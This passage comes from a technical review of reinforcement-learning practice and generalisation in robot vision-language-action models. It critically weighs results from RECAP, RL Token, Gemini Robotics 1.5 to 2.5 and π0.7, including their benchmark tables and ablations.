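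Amin and colleagues report the number of practice attempts but not the hours. If every attempt had run to its time limit, the several robots together would have practiced for about 33 hours on T-shirts and shorts, 47 on espresso, 102 on varied laundry and 320 on boxes. They probably spent less time moving than this, since successful attempts end early, but these estimates leave out the time spent resetting the scene.

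RECAP also beat the PPO variant and advantage-weighted regression when all three learned from the same recordings, though the researchers compared them only on T-shirts and shorts. Advantage-weighted regression, which imitates good actions more strongly and largely ignores bad ones, produced a much slower policy. In a July 2026 conference version of the paper, Amin and colleagues add a test that leaves the robot's autonomous attempts out of training. Throughput on the same task was lower, which suggests that the robot learned something from its own practice that people had not shown it.

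Another experiment tested whether RECAP could remove a specific fault. The researchers laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the robot to fold it with the collar facing down, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of practice, the robot succeeded 97 per cent of the time, which is good evidence that RECAP can do this. Amin and colleagues present the result as learning without human corrections, but the appendix to their original paper lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment, so the evidence for that claim is weak.

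Other groups have begun to test the method. In *SimPT* (2026), RECAP raised average success in simulation from 66.6 to 76.5 per cent. The same study found a weakness in the labels. RECAP's value function scores the recordings it trained on, so it can memorise how an attempt ended instead of learning to recognise progress. To fix this, *SimPT* splits the recordings into five parts, scores each part with a value function trained on the other four, and smooths out rapid fluctuations in the predictions. On a real robot plugging in a network cable, the revised method succeeded in 24 of 25 scenarios, including all 18 in which standard RECAP succeeded. If the two methods were equally good, all six differences would favour the same method about 3 per cent of the time.

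### The RL Token method

Each round of RECAP retrains the whole VLA, which takes an average of about 200 hours on a high-end data-centre processor. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the VLA unchanged and trains a very small network beside it. The method, also from Physical Intelligence, is meant for the few seconds of a task that need the most precision, such as when the robot lines up a screwdriver with a screw.

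The researchers first fine-tune π0.6 on one to ten hours of demonstrations and train an extra network to compress the VLA's internal features into a single list of numbers, the RL token. A decoder has to rebuild the original features from that list, so the token must retain most of what they contain. The VLA and the compressor then stay fixed while two small networks learn from practice. For three of the four tasks, each of these networks has two layers of 256 units.

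One of the small networks, the critic, estimates how well things will go if the robot carries out a given chunk of ten commands. The other, the actor, receives the RL token, the state of the robot and the chunk ã that the VLA proposes. It outputs a revised chunk a, and training adjusts it to minimise

−Q(x, a) + β‖a − ã‖²,

where Q is the critic's estimate and x stands for the token and the robot's state. The first term rewards changes that the critic expects to help. The second penalises straying from the VLA's proposal. (This β is unrelated to the one in RECAP.) Because the critic is itself a network, it shows the actor which way to change each command, and the VLA's flow-matching probabilities are never needed.

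The actor can produce only one kind of movement at a time, so on its own it might average a path to the left of a kettle with one to the right. The VLA's proposal, which the actor receives as input, already goes to one side. The researchers leave the proposal out of the actor's input in half of the training examples so that the actor doesn't simply copy it.

The robot gets a reward of 1 when a person confirms success, but the reward is worth less the later it comes. If its value fell by 1 per cent with each step, success after 66 steps would be worth about 0.52 and success after 228 steps about 0.10. This gives the robot an incentive to finish quickly, which imitation cannot provide.

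According to Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the robot's median attempt at plugging in an Ethernet cable took 228 steps (4.6 seconds) before practice and 66 steps (1.3 seconds) afterwards. Human operators needed 146 steps, and half of the trained robot's attempts were faster than every demonstration. The original VLA tended to approach the socket, back off and try again. After practice, the robot pushed the plug straight in and, if it caught, pressed and wiggled it, a technique that does not appear in the demonstrations.

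Xu and colleagues ran 400 to 1,000 practice episodes per task, which produced between 15 minutes and five hours of robot data. They then tested each policy 50 times on the difficult phase alone. The robot became about three times as fast at plugging in the Ethernet cable and a charger, which it could already do reliably. The success rate rose more on the harder tasks of fastening a zip tie and driving a screw, where it went from 20 to 65 per cent. Success rates on the whole task also improved, but they were lower than on the difficult phase alone because the robot sometimes fumbled the earlier steps.

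Comparisons on the Ethernet task help separate the effect of human corrections from that of RL practice. Fine-tuning the VLA on demonstrations and the human corrections, without RL, produced a policy that succeeded about as often as RL Token but did the task much more slowly. Two older RL methods that choose one command at a time failed to learn the task. One of them, HIL-SERL, was designed for 10 commands a second but ran here at 50, without its usual limits on where the arm may go, so its failure is weak evidence of how it performs in its normal setting. Replacing the RL token with features from a standard image network halved throughput, which suggests that the VLA's features contain useful information about the task.

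### What practice costs in human time

For π∗0.6, raters judged every attempt against several quality criteria, and other people reset the scene and watched for mistakes. About half of the espresso attempts included corrections. RL Token needs less data but close human supervision. During training, a person decides when the VLA should hand over to the small network, labels each attempt a success or failure when it ends, and steps in if the robot gets stuck. Collecting 15 minutes of practice data for the Ethernet task took two hours.

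Developers can get more out of those hours by causing problems on purpose. For *RePO-VLA* (2026), researchers made objects slip or knocked them out of place and recorded the recoveries, which gave them many more examples of serious trouble than waiting for the robot's own mistakes. Xu and colleagues suggest that learned models could take over the scoring and determine when to switch networks, but a person or another robot would still have to unplug the cable.

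### Practising in simulation

A simulator can reset a scene instantly and automatically check whether the cup is in the sink. It also makes policy-gradient methods practical. RLinf's *πRL* describes one that works with flow-matching models. The method adds controlled randomness to each step that turns noise into actions, so that the step's probability can be calculated. On ManiSkill3, a simulated set of tasks, this raised π0's success rate from 38.4 to 78.8 per cent.

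Much of a gain made in simulation can disappear on a real robot, because simulators model inaccurately how surfaces stick, slip and bend. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested this with Kim and colleagues' improved version of OpenVLA, modified to output tokens instead of continuous values. The model was trained only in simulation, first on demonstrations and then with RL. Its average success across five real tasks was 5.6 per cent after demonstrations alone and 33.4 per cent after RL, so the robot still failed about two attempts in three.

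*Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) reports better results from limiting what is learned in simulation. The VLA learns from real demonstrations, and a second policy learns in simulation to add corrections to its commands. The second policy uses the positions and orientations of objects. During training, the researchers added errors to these measurements or removed them at random so that the policy would tolerate imperfect ones. On five tasks with a real Franka arm, the success rate rose from 42 to 76 per cent with no RL on the real robot. The successful attempts could then serve as new demonstrations for the VLA.

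*VLaRL* (2026) also adds corrections learned in simulation, which improved real performance on all four tasks with both VLAs tested. However, the size of the gain in simulation did not reliably predict the size of the real gain. With one VLA, the real robot was already far better at stacking cups than the simulated one, and the corrections added little.

Another option is to continue training on real demonstrations during reinforcement learning in simulation, so that the model doesn't forget what it learned from them. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) trained a VLA this way, and the VLA did better overall on real robots than a model trained on real and simulated demonstrations without reinforcement learning.

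### Whether practice on one task helps with others

The results for π∗0.6 don't show whether practising one task changes a robot's performance on others. Amin and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task and tested it in the setting where it had practised. A robot that has learned to make espresso faster may be better, worse or no different at folding shirts. RL Token's design prevents practice from affecting performance elsewhere, because the small network is trained for one phase of one task and the VLA does not change.

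Some evidence suggests that gains carry over to new versions of the same task. *PF-RL* (2026) describes two rounds of practice on four two-armed tasks, including folding clothes and arranging flowers, with only 20 attempts per task in each round. The improved policy still performed well with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and lighting. In *WCM* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on 50 real recordings of a robot picking up a carrot, then continued with RL in simulation. On the real robot, the model was then slightly worse at grasping the carrot but significantly better at grasping other objects. These policies may need to change little about how they move, so the results are closer to handling a new object than to learning a new action.

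A harder test is to have a robot practise some tasks and then measure it on others. *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (November 2026) varies the number of tasks a robot practises and finds that improvement spreads to other tasks when the practice is varied enough. It spreads considerably more with methods that learn a critic than with those that adjust the policy directly from results. So a specialist's gains probably don't spread because it has practised only one task.

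*Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), also from November, describes a general reasoning model that was trained with RL to control simulated robots and then tested on a real two-armed robot it had never used. The original model failed all 30 trials. After training only on LIBERO, which simulates a one-armed robot, it succeeded in 7 of 30, although both the tasks and the robot were new to it. Further training on simulated versions of the two test tasks raised this to 18. Across nine tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the final model's average score changed by just 0.15 points.

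Researchers disagree about how much a model forgets when it practises. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes forgetting as a central danger, especially when the reward covers far fewer behaviours than the original training. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) finds little forgetting when a VLA practises one task after another. It argues that policy gradients mostly shift probability between actions the model already takes, whereas imitation can force it towards actions it would almost never have chosen. The two accounts are compatible, because forgetting returned when the researchers removed any one of several ingredients from their method. RECAP trains by imitation with labels, so the argument about policy gradients does not directly apply to it.

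One way round the problem is to practise many tasks with the same model. In *Learning While Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots pooled their attempts and human corrections to improve a single VLA on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. The model's average success rate reached 95 per cent, with the largest gains on the longest tasks. This shows that one model can hold several practised skills at once, though it had practised all eight tasks. Physical Intelligence instead trained specialists separately, then distilled what they learned into its general model π0.7.

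## Google's own trials, from RT-1 to Gemini Robotics 2

Google has tested instruction-following policies on real robots since RT-1 in 2022, so its results cover more versions than most developers' do. But it changed the robots, the tasks and often the scoring between releases, so a higher score is evidence of progress only if Google also ran an older model through the same test. The last column of the table shows where it did.

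| Model | Released | Robots | Compared in the same test with |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | December 2022 | One-armed wheeled robot | Earlier robot policies |
| RT-2 | July 2023 | The same robot | RT-1 |
| Gemini Robotics | March 2025 | Two-armed ALOHA, with retrained copies for other robots | π0 and a diffusion policy |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | September 2025 | ALOHA, two-armed Franka, Apollo humanoid | Gemini Robotics and On-Device 1 |
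| Gemini Robotics 2 | July 2026 | Apollo 2 humanoid, Franka Duo | No other model in the launch chart |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 | July 2026 | Several two-armed robots | On-Device 1 |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5 | November 2026 | Apollo 2, Franka Duo | An unnamed earlier baseline |

### RT-1 and RT-2

Google tested RT-1 in more than 3,000 trials, mostly in office kitchens. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts at instructions from its training data and 76 per cent of attempts at new ones. The new instructions combined familiar skills and objects in new ways, so they did not require new movements. Changing the background lowered the success rate to 59 per cent.

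In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 matched RT-1 on seen tasks and succeeded about twice as often on unseen ones. This is the best-controlled comparison between versions in the line, because Google used the same robot data and the same tests for both models, although RT-2 was also a far larger network.

The two sets of trials also show how much a score depends on the test. RT-1 scored 97 per cent on seen tasks in its own trials and 92 per cent in RT-2's. On unseen cases, it scored 76 per cent in its own trials, where only the instruction was new, but 32 per cent in RT-2's, where the objects and surroundings were new. RT-2 scored a little over 60 per cent on unseen cases, so comparing that with the 76 per cent from RT-1's own trials would wrongly suggest that RT-2 was the weaker model.

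Brohan and colleagues acknowledged that web data had given RT-2 no new motions, and suggested video of people as one possible source of them.

### Gemini Robotics and its specialists

Google's next big change came in March 2025. In *Gemini Robotics*, the Gemini Robotics Team (2025) further trained Gemini 2.0, a general VLM, to understand physical scenes, for example by pointing at objects, predicting where to grasp them and matching points between camera views. This produced a VLM called Gemini Robotics-ER (for "embodied reasoning"). Training with robot actions then produced the VLA, Gemini Robotics.

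The main robot was now ALOHA, a pair of arms with two-fingered grippers. The tasks included wrapping a wire around headphones and taking a bottle out of a bag's side pocket. These need more dexterity than most of what RT-1 did, but part of the change comes from the hardware, because a one-armed robot cannot hold headphones with one gripper and wind the wire with another.

For the hardest tasks, Google added an optional training stage that turned the general model into a specialist. Specialist models folded an origami fox and played a card game. The team also reports that the model could learn new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations, and that further training adapted it to a different two-armed robot and to a humanoid. The origami fox is therefore evidence of how dexterous the model can be after extra training on one task, but not of what the general model can do with an unfamiliar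 instruction.

Google tested the general model separately on changes in appearance, wording and movement. According to *gemini robotics* (2025), a blogger's notes on the report, the baselines were a diffusion policy trained on many tasks and Google's reimplementation of π0. Gemini Robotics did better than both. The π0 result would be stronger evidence if Physical Intelligence had trained and tuned the model, because a developer has less reason to get the best out of a rival's method. RT-2 was not a baseline, so the tests don't measure Google's progress since 2023.

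In a footnote, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) later described the models adapted to the Franka and the humanoid less favorably, as specialists with "little generalization beyond variations of the trained tasks". In March 2025, then, Google could adapt its model to a new robot body, but the adapted model lost much of its generality.

### One model for three robots

Version 1.5, from September 2025, was meant to fix this. A single copy controls Apptronik's Apollo humanoid, a two-armed Franka and ALOHA without further training. Google trained it on recordings from all three robots, covering thousands of tasks, and on text, images and video from the web.

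The team also built a larger benchmark, with 230 tasks. In every comparison, it alternated between the models on the same robot in the same work area, so that a worn gripper or a change in the light would affect all of them. (During development, more than 90 per cent of test episodes took place in simulation. The simulator ranked models in much the same order as the real robots did, which let the team discard weak designs cheaply.)

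Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* model page gives the average progress score in each category.

| Category | What differs from the training data | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| In distribution | Nothing important | 0.83 |
| Visual | Background, lighting, textures or extra objects | 0.81 |
| Instruction | Wording, typing errors, language or level of detail | 0.76 |
| Task | A new task in a new place | 0.70 |
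| Action | Starting positions or objects that require different movements | 0.54 |

These scores appear to be for ALOHA, the only robot on which the team compared version 1.5 with both older models. Version 1.5 scored higher than both in every category, with substantial gains in instruction, action and task generalisation. Since all three models were given the same test, this is good evidence that version 1.5 was better overall at these tasks, but it doesn't show which change caused the improvement.

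The robot's score barely fell with a new background but fell by about a third when the required movement changed. This fits the pattern since RT-2 of models handling unfamiliar sights and words better than unfamiliar motions. But the categories contain different tasks, so comparisons between them are only rough. The team calls task generalisation the most comprehensive category because it combines new sights, new instructions and adapted movements, yet the robot scored higher there (0.70) than in the action category (0.54), possibly because many new tasks can be done with familiar reaching and placing, whereas the action tests deliberately change the movement.

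On the Franka and Apollo, the team compared version 1.5 only with Gemini Robotics On-Device, a smaller model from June 2025 that runs on the robot's own computer. Version 1.5 did significantly better in every category, but the team warns that this is "not an apples-to-apples comparison", because the older model had less training data and needed a separate copy for each robot.

### Motion transfer between robots

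To find out what had improved generalisation, the team trained three versions of the model. The first used data from a single robot, the second used data from all three robots, and the third used data from all three with a new architecture and training recipe called motion transfer. Adding the other robots' data generally helped, and motion transfer made that data more useful.

A harder test used tasks that the model had seen only on a different robot. For example, ALOHA had to do tasks recorded only on the Franka, and Apollo tasks recorded only on ALOHA. Models trained on a single robot did poorly. The full version did much better, completing some of the tasks rather than earning only partial credit. How much each of the two ingredients helped varied by robot.

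| Robot | Its own training data | Effect of other robots' data | Added effect of motion transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALOHA | Large amount | Small by itself | Clear improvement |
| Two-armed Franka | Moderate amount | Helpful | Further improvement |
| Apollo humanoid | Scarce | Largest improvement of the three | Less pronounced |

This is stronger evidence of transfer between robots than the Open X-Embodiment results, where many of the transferred skills were new combinations of reaching and placing. Here the model had to perform a whole task on a robot for which it had no demonstrations of that task. But the task was in its training data, so the test shows that a learned skill can transfer from one robot to another, not that the model can develop a new one.

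Motion transfer helped the Apollo humanoid least, although it would be most valuable for humanoids because their data are so scarce. The team suggests that the method works less well when two bodies are very different. But Apollo had the least data as well as the least similar body, so the lack of data could also explain the result. Separating the two explanations would require a test on a humanoid with plenty of data, or on a simpler robot with very little.

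Outsiders cannot easily repeat the experiment. The team says motion transfer is meant to give the model a common understanding of movement across robots, but does not explain how the method works.

### Thinking before acting

Version 1.5 can also write out its reasoning before it moves. Told to sort clothes by colour, it might first write that it should move the gripper left, closer to the clothes, and then generate the commands for that movement. The text becomes part of the model's input, so each command is based on a short, specific description as well as the original request. The team argues that this splits one hard problem into two easier ones. Breaking a request into small steps draws on the VLM's existing knowledge of pictures and language, and "move left" is easier to convert into motor commands than "sort the clothes".

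For the ablation, the team ran the same model on multi-step tasks with and without thinking. Thinking improved task progress by a sizeable amount. Differences in training data cannot explain the gain, because the weights were identical. But a model that has learned to rely on its written thoughts may do worse without them than one that never learned to write any, and the team did not include the second kind of model in the comparison.

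The written thoughts also let people follow the robot's plan. In one example, Apollo was packing objects into a bag when a water bottle slipped from its right hand and landed near its left. Its next thought was to pick up the bottle with the left hand, and it did. Apollo also went from picking up a tennis ball to putting it in the bag without a separate program telling it that the grasp had succeeded.

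The team's eight longest tasks included finding out which foods are safe for someone with a nut allergy, packing a suitcase and returning a rearranged desk to its original state. The thinking VLA alone reached at most 44 per cent progress on any of them. The team then added a planner to choose the steps and judge when each was finished. The planner was either Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary model, or Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which was specially trained. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, progress was often close to 80 per cent.

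| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as planner | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan or instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Ending a step too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
| VLA could not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for nearly three quarters of the reduction. VLA failures also fell, from 13 to 9 per cent, even though both systems used the same VLA. That drop could be due to chance, or the better planner may have given instructions that were easier to carry out.

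These appear, from the table's heading, to be failure rates for individual steps. If so, and if failures were independent, a robot would have about an 11 per cent chance of completing all nine steps of the longest task without a failure. A progress score near 80 per cent therefore depends on partial credit and on the robot recovering from failures. The Franka's results also benefited from extra training for these long tasks, while ALOHA used the general model unchanged.

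### Whole-body control and five-fingered hands

Google's earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, so the robot could work only at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced a model that also controls the legs. When told to put a watering can in a green bin on the bottom shelf, the Apollo 2 humanoid walks to a table, picks up the can, takes a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. The same model controls hands with five fingers and 22 degrees of freedom (independent ways to move), whereas a two-fingered gripper only opens and closes.

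Google published a success rate for each of 11 tasks, and Utomo's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026) lists all 11 rates. One copy of the model did all 11 tasks, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*.

| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
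| | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, five-fingered SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| | Tie a rubbish bag | 44% |
| | Seal a ziplock bag | 40% |
| | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| | Use a dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| | Collect assorted tools into a kit | 78.9% |
| | General picking and placing | 74.2% |

Google's previous models did not control a humanoid's legs, so the whole-body results show a new capability even though the chart includes no older model. The capability is not yet reliable, as Apollo 2 failed more often than it succeeded when picking things up from the floor, which presumably takes more crouching and balance than working at a shelf. Parada also concedes that the robots need to move faster.

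With the five-fingered hands, the average over the five tasks is 49 per cent, but it falls to 38 per cent without the easy task of removing a bulb. Utomo attributes the difference between the two bulb tasks to alignment, since a robot has to keep a bulb straight while screwing it in, whereas taking one out is more forgiving. The same robot and hand did both tasks, so the hardware alone cannot explain the difference.

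All five rates are multiples of 4 per cent, as they would be if each task was attempted 25 times. With that many attempts, a measured rate of 36 per cent would be compatible with a true rate from about 20 to 55 per cent. The bulb removal would still clearly be the easiest task, but the order of the other four would be unreliable.

The gripper and the five-fingered hand did different tasks on different robots, so the chart can't show whether grippers work better than hands, though Utomo and humanoid.guide both read it roughly that way. For example, the figures don't show how well a Franka Duo would tie a rubbish bag. A fair comparison would test a gripper and a hand on the same robot with the same tasks. Google describes dexterous work with several fingers as still challenging, and it deserves some credit for publishing the low numbers. Utomo looked for comparable figures from Figure, Tesla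 and Unitree and found none.

There is even less evidence on generalisation. Google DeepMind claims on its *Gemini Robotics 2* page that the model can do tasks it has not been trained on, but gives no figures. The launch chart does not separate seen from unseen cases. The gripper's 74.2 per cent for picking and placing is not comparable with version 1.5's 0.70 for new tasks, because the first is a success rate and the second gives partial credit. Running both models on version 1.5's 230 tasks would show whether the newer one generalises further.

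### Adapting a smaller model to new robots

On-Device 2, the smaller model released alongside Gemini Robotics 2, runs without a network connection. It uses Gemma, Google's family of small open models, and technology from version 1.5, including motion transfer. Parada reports that it can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples.

Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) compares the model with On-Device 1 on two robots that were new to both models at this final stage of training. One was built from the SO101, a cheap open-source arm, and the other came from the robot maker Dexmate. The researchers trained both models on increasing amounts of data, measured in average hours per task.

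| Robot | Model | Success with the least data | Success with the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SO101 | On-Device 1 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| SO101 | On-Device 2 | 6.7% | 53.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 1 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Dexmate | On-Device 2 | 24.4% | 75.6% |

On both robots, the new model scored slightly higher at first and then improved much faster. Its lead is unlikely to be chance. Even if each SO101 figure came from only 15 attempts, the new model would have finished with eight successes to the other's one, and two equally good models would differ that much only about 1 per cent of the time.

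This comparison is some of the best evidence from Google's models that a newer version learns to control a new robot body more easily. Both models trained on the new robots before the test, so it does not show zero-shot transfer. The older model needed a separate copy for each robot, while the newer one learned from several kinds of robot from the start. That broader training probably helped, but the underlying language model and other parts of the training may also have changed, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

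According to its model card, On-Device 2 has limited ability to generalise to tasks unlike those in its training data or to control robots with many degrees of freedom. Google tested it mainly on stationary two-armed robots and treats mobile robots and whole-body control as outside the model's scope.

### Gemini Robotics 2.5 and its baseline

Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) announced the next version on 10 November 2026, just over three months after Gemini Robotics 2. One change was that thousands of simulated practice exercises supplemented real demonstrations in the training data, according to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026). Gemini 4 Argon generated the exercises in simulated copies of real scenes, which it built from images. It also analyzed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested possible fixes in simulation and on real robots.

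Google tested version 2.5 on more than 200 real-world tasks. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), the success rate was 30 to 100 per cent higher than an earlier baseline's, depending on the type of task, and the robot worked 20 to 30 per cent faster. These gains are relative, so a 100 per cent increase means the success rate doubled, for example from 40 to 80 per cent. That is possible only if the baseline succeeded at most half the time.

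智东西 also lists results for individual tasks.

| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

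These seven tasks must lean towards those on which the new model improved most, because even the smallest relative gain, about 159 per cent for the mug, is well above the range that Google gives for whole types of task. The results are still useful evidence of dexterity, because untying a bow and hanging up a cardigan involve soft materials that change shape as the robot handles them. However, a baseline of zero may mean only that the older model had never trained on the task. The gain would then show the value of demonstrating the task rather than a general increase in skill.

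Neither Chinese report names the baseline for version 2.5, and it may not have been Gemini Robotics 2 as tested in July. That model scored 32 per cent on its dustpan task, while the baseline scored zero on one that sounds much the same, so the model, the robot or the task was different. The increase from 32 to 52 per cent therefore cannot be treated as progress between July and November.

Google also added a way to steer version 2.5's movements away from hazards while the robot is working. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33 per cent near obstacles and 43 per cent near people. Steering could make the same skills usable in more crowded places.

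In July, Parada described human-level dexterity as something Google was still working towards. By November, Google DeepMind had credited its new model with it on the *Gemini Robotics 2.5* page. The published results do not support that claim, because they include no comparison with people doing the same tasks, and the robot still failed to fold trousers in three of five attempts.

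## Physical Intelligence's own trials, from π0 to π0.7

When Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April 2026, it also tested π0.5 and π0.6 on many of the same tasks, so its recent progress is easier to follow than Google's. Like Google, the company chose its own tasks, and each new model had more varied training data as well as a new design.

π0, from October 2024, was mainly a demonstration of dexterity. The researchers fine-tuned it separately for difficult tasks such as folding laundry and building boxes, and gave it ten attempts at each. It earned more than half of the available points, but these results belong to specialists. π0.5, from April 2025, was a test of new places. Wheeled robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in three real homes that were absent from the training data, while most comparisons between versions took place in mock rooms. The chores themselves were familiar.

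π0.6 followed later in 2025, and Physical Intelligence mostly showed what fine-tuned copies of it could do. These included the π∗0.6 models that practised making espresso, the versions with MEM's memory, and the copies that took on what Physical Intelligence called the Robot Olympics, a series of very difficult manipulation tasks. By early 2026, then, the company had dexterous specialists and a general model that could work in unfamiliar homes. π0.7 was its attempt to get both from a single model.

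### What goes into the prompt

π0.7 can receive much more than the short task description given to earlier models in the line. Ai and colleagues explain this with the example of peeling vegetables.

| Part of the prompt | Example | Source during training | Source when the robot works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Peel vegetables | Human annotation | The user |
| Subtask | Pick up the peeler | Human annotation of each segment | A planning model or a person |
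| Speed | 8,000 steps | Length of the recording, to the nearest 500 steps | A length that only 15 per cent of the task's recordings beat |
| Quality | 5 | A score from 1 to 5 | Always 5 |
| Mistake | False | People mark the segments that contain errors | Always false |
| Control mode | Joint | The type of command in the training example | The developer's choice for the task |
| Subgoal images | The gripper holding the peeler | Later frames of the recording, or generated images | An image generator |

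At 50 commands a second, 8,000 steps last 160 seconds. During training, the software randomly leaves out parts of the prompt so that the model can work when some are missing. For instance, it omits all three labels for speed, quality and mistakes in 15 per cent of examples.

Subgoal images appear in only a quarter of the training examples. Each image shows the near future, so the model only has to predict which commands lead there from the current frame. DreamZero solves the same inverse-dynamics problem. The researchers found that π0.7 learned this task much faster than it learned to act without an image.

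The pictures come from a separate 14-billion-parameter model, which the researchers built from BAGEL, an existing image generator and editor. It receives the current camera images and a step such as "open the fridge door", and generates what each camera should show when the step is complete. These pictures can show details that the instruction doesn't specify, such as how the gripper should hold the handle. The generator was also trained on web images and human video, so its pictures can include information that is missing from the robot recordings.

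Generating a new set of subgoal images takes 1.25 seconds on four data-centre processors. The robot keeps moving in the meantime, and it requests new images when the step changes or after four seconds. π0.7 itself takes 38 to 127 milliseconds per chunk of actions on one such processor, depending on whether it uses memory and subgoal images.

### Training on failures without copying them

π0.7's training data include poor demonstrations, failed attempts and recordings that earlier models produced while Physical Intelligence was testing them. Some come from π∗0.6's practice sessions. A model that imitated all of this without distinction would learn the failures along with the successes.

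Suppose a set of espresso recordings contains 60 clean grasps of the portafilter and 40 fumbles. Without labels, imitation reproduces the mixture, and the robot fumbles about 40 per cent of the time. If the fumbles carry a low quality score and a mistake label, the network can learn separate patterns for

π(action | observation, quality 5, no mistake) and π(action | observation, quality 2, mistake).

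When the robot works, its prompt always specifies the first pattern. The fumbles are still useful because they expose the network to more of the situations a robot can get into. RECAP's "Advantage: positive" label works on the same principle, but RECAP uses a value function to rate individual actions. For π0.7, people score whole episodes and roughly mark the segments that contain mistakes, so any fumble they overlook counts as good behaviour.

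For dexterous tasks, the researchers also exaggerate the effect of the labels, using a method called classifier-free guidance. At each flow-matching step, the network calculates one direction with the labels and one without them, and the robot's computer uses

direction = with labels + β × (with labels − without labels),

where β is between 1.3 and 2.2. Suppose a quick grasp appears in 40 per cent of all recordings but in 60 per cent of those with the best labels. Asking for the best labels makes the robot use the quick grasp 60 per cent of the time. With β at 1.3, the figure would in theory rise to about 81 per cent.

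Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the speed, quality and mistake labels and another without recordings from autonomous test runs, to measure what each contributes. They tested both on the laundry, espresso and box tasks from the π∗0.6 trials. The full model did better than either version on every task, and the gap was widest in throughput. A model trained without the labels also cannot use the guidance method, so the first comparison measures the combined effect of the labels and the guidance.

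Another experiment tested whether poor data help or hurt. The researchers ranked their human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed, then made four training sets: the best 30 per cent, the best 50 per cent, the best 80 per cent and all of them. They trained one model with labels and one without on each set. The robot kept improving as the set grew if the model was trained with labels, even though the average demonstration got worse, but adding the poorer demonstrations without labels could make the robot worse.

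This is good evidence that labels make mediocre data useful, although it covers only one task, and a familiar one.

In the last ablation, the researchers trained one model without the 20 per cent of the data that had the most varied tasks and another without a random 20 per cent, then tested both on short tasks for which they had collected no demonstrations. The first model did much worse, although both had trained on the same amount of data. Variety therefore mattered more than volume, as it did when Black and colleagues changed the number of homes in π0.5's training data. However, the most varied fifth of the data is also the most likely to contain tasks similar to the test tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the model lost a general ability to handle new tasks or the particular examples it was adapting.

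### One general model against the specialists

Specialist models had performed all the most dexterous tasks in the company's earlier trials, so Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with them directly, without training it further for any task.

| Tasks | Specialists | How π0.7 compared |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of laundry, espresso, cardboard boxes | π∗0.6, trained by practice | Similar success rates; higher throughput on varied laundry and boxes |
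| Making a peanut butter sandwich, turning a shirt the right way out, driving through a self-closing door, slicing a courgette, peeling fruit and vegetables, changing a bin bag | π0.6, fine-tuned on demonstrations | Close to the specialists' task progress |
| Swapping three mugs, finding a hidden object, scooping coffee beans, cleaning a window | π0.6 with MEM, fine-tuned for some of the tasks | Similar or better task progress |

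A single π0.7 model can make an espresso and then fold a shirt, whereas with π∗0.6 each task needed its own model. The Robot Olympics tasks in the middle row had also required fine-tuning a few months earlier.

The results in the table do not test generalisation, because all these tasks were in the training data. π0.7 also did not reach the specialists' level independently, because it learned from recordings of the π∗0.6 models practising. The version trained without autonomous recordings was slower. The results show that one network can learn what several specialists learned, which the π∗0.6 trials had not settled.

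It is less certain how closely π0.7 matches the specialists, because the researchers do not report how many attempts the robot made at each task, and a small number could easily hide a moderate difference. The scores in the second and third rows also include partial credit. For example, changing the bin bag is worth 12 points, and a robot gets six of them for taking the bin out of its cupboard and removing the old bag.

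### Following instructions in unfamiliar rooms

The 14 instruction scenarios took place in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. In each scenario, the robot received three to six instructions in sequence, such as tidying items away, opening furniture or cleaning up a spill, which together achieved a goal. π0.7 followed a clearly larger share of the instructions than π0.5 or π0.6.

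The score counts individual instructions across all the scenarios, so a robot could score well without finishing many of the goals. The person who wrote the sequence of instructions had already done the planning, so the improvement was in the robot's ability to act on each instruction in a cluttered room where many other actions were possible.

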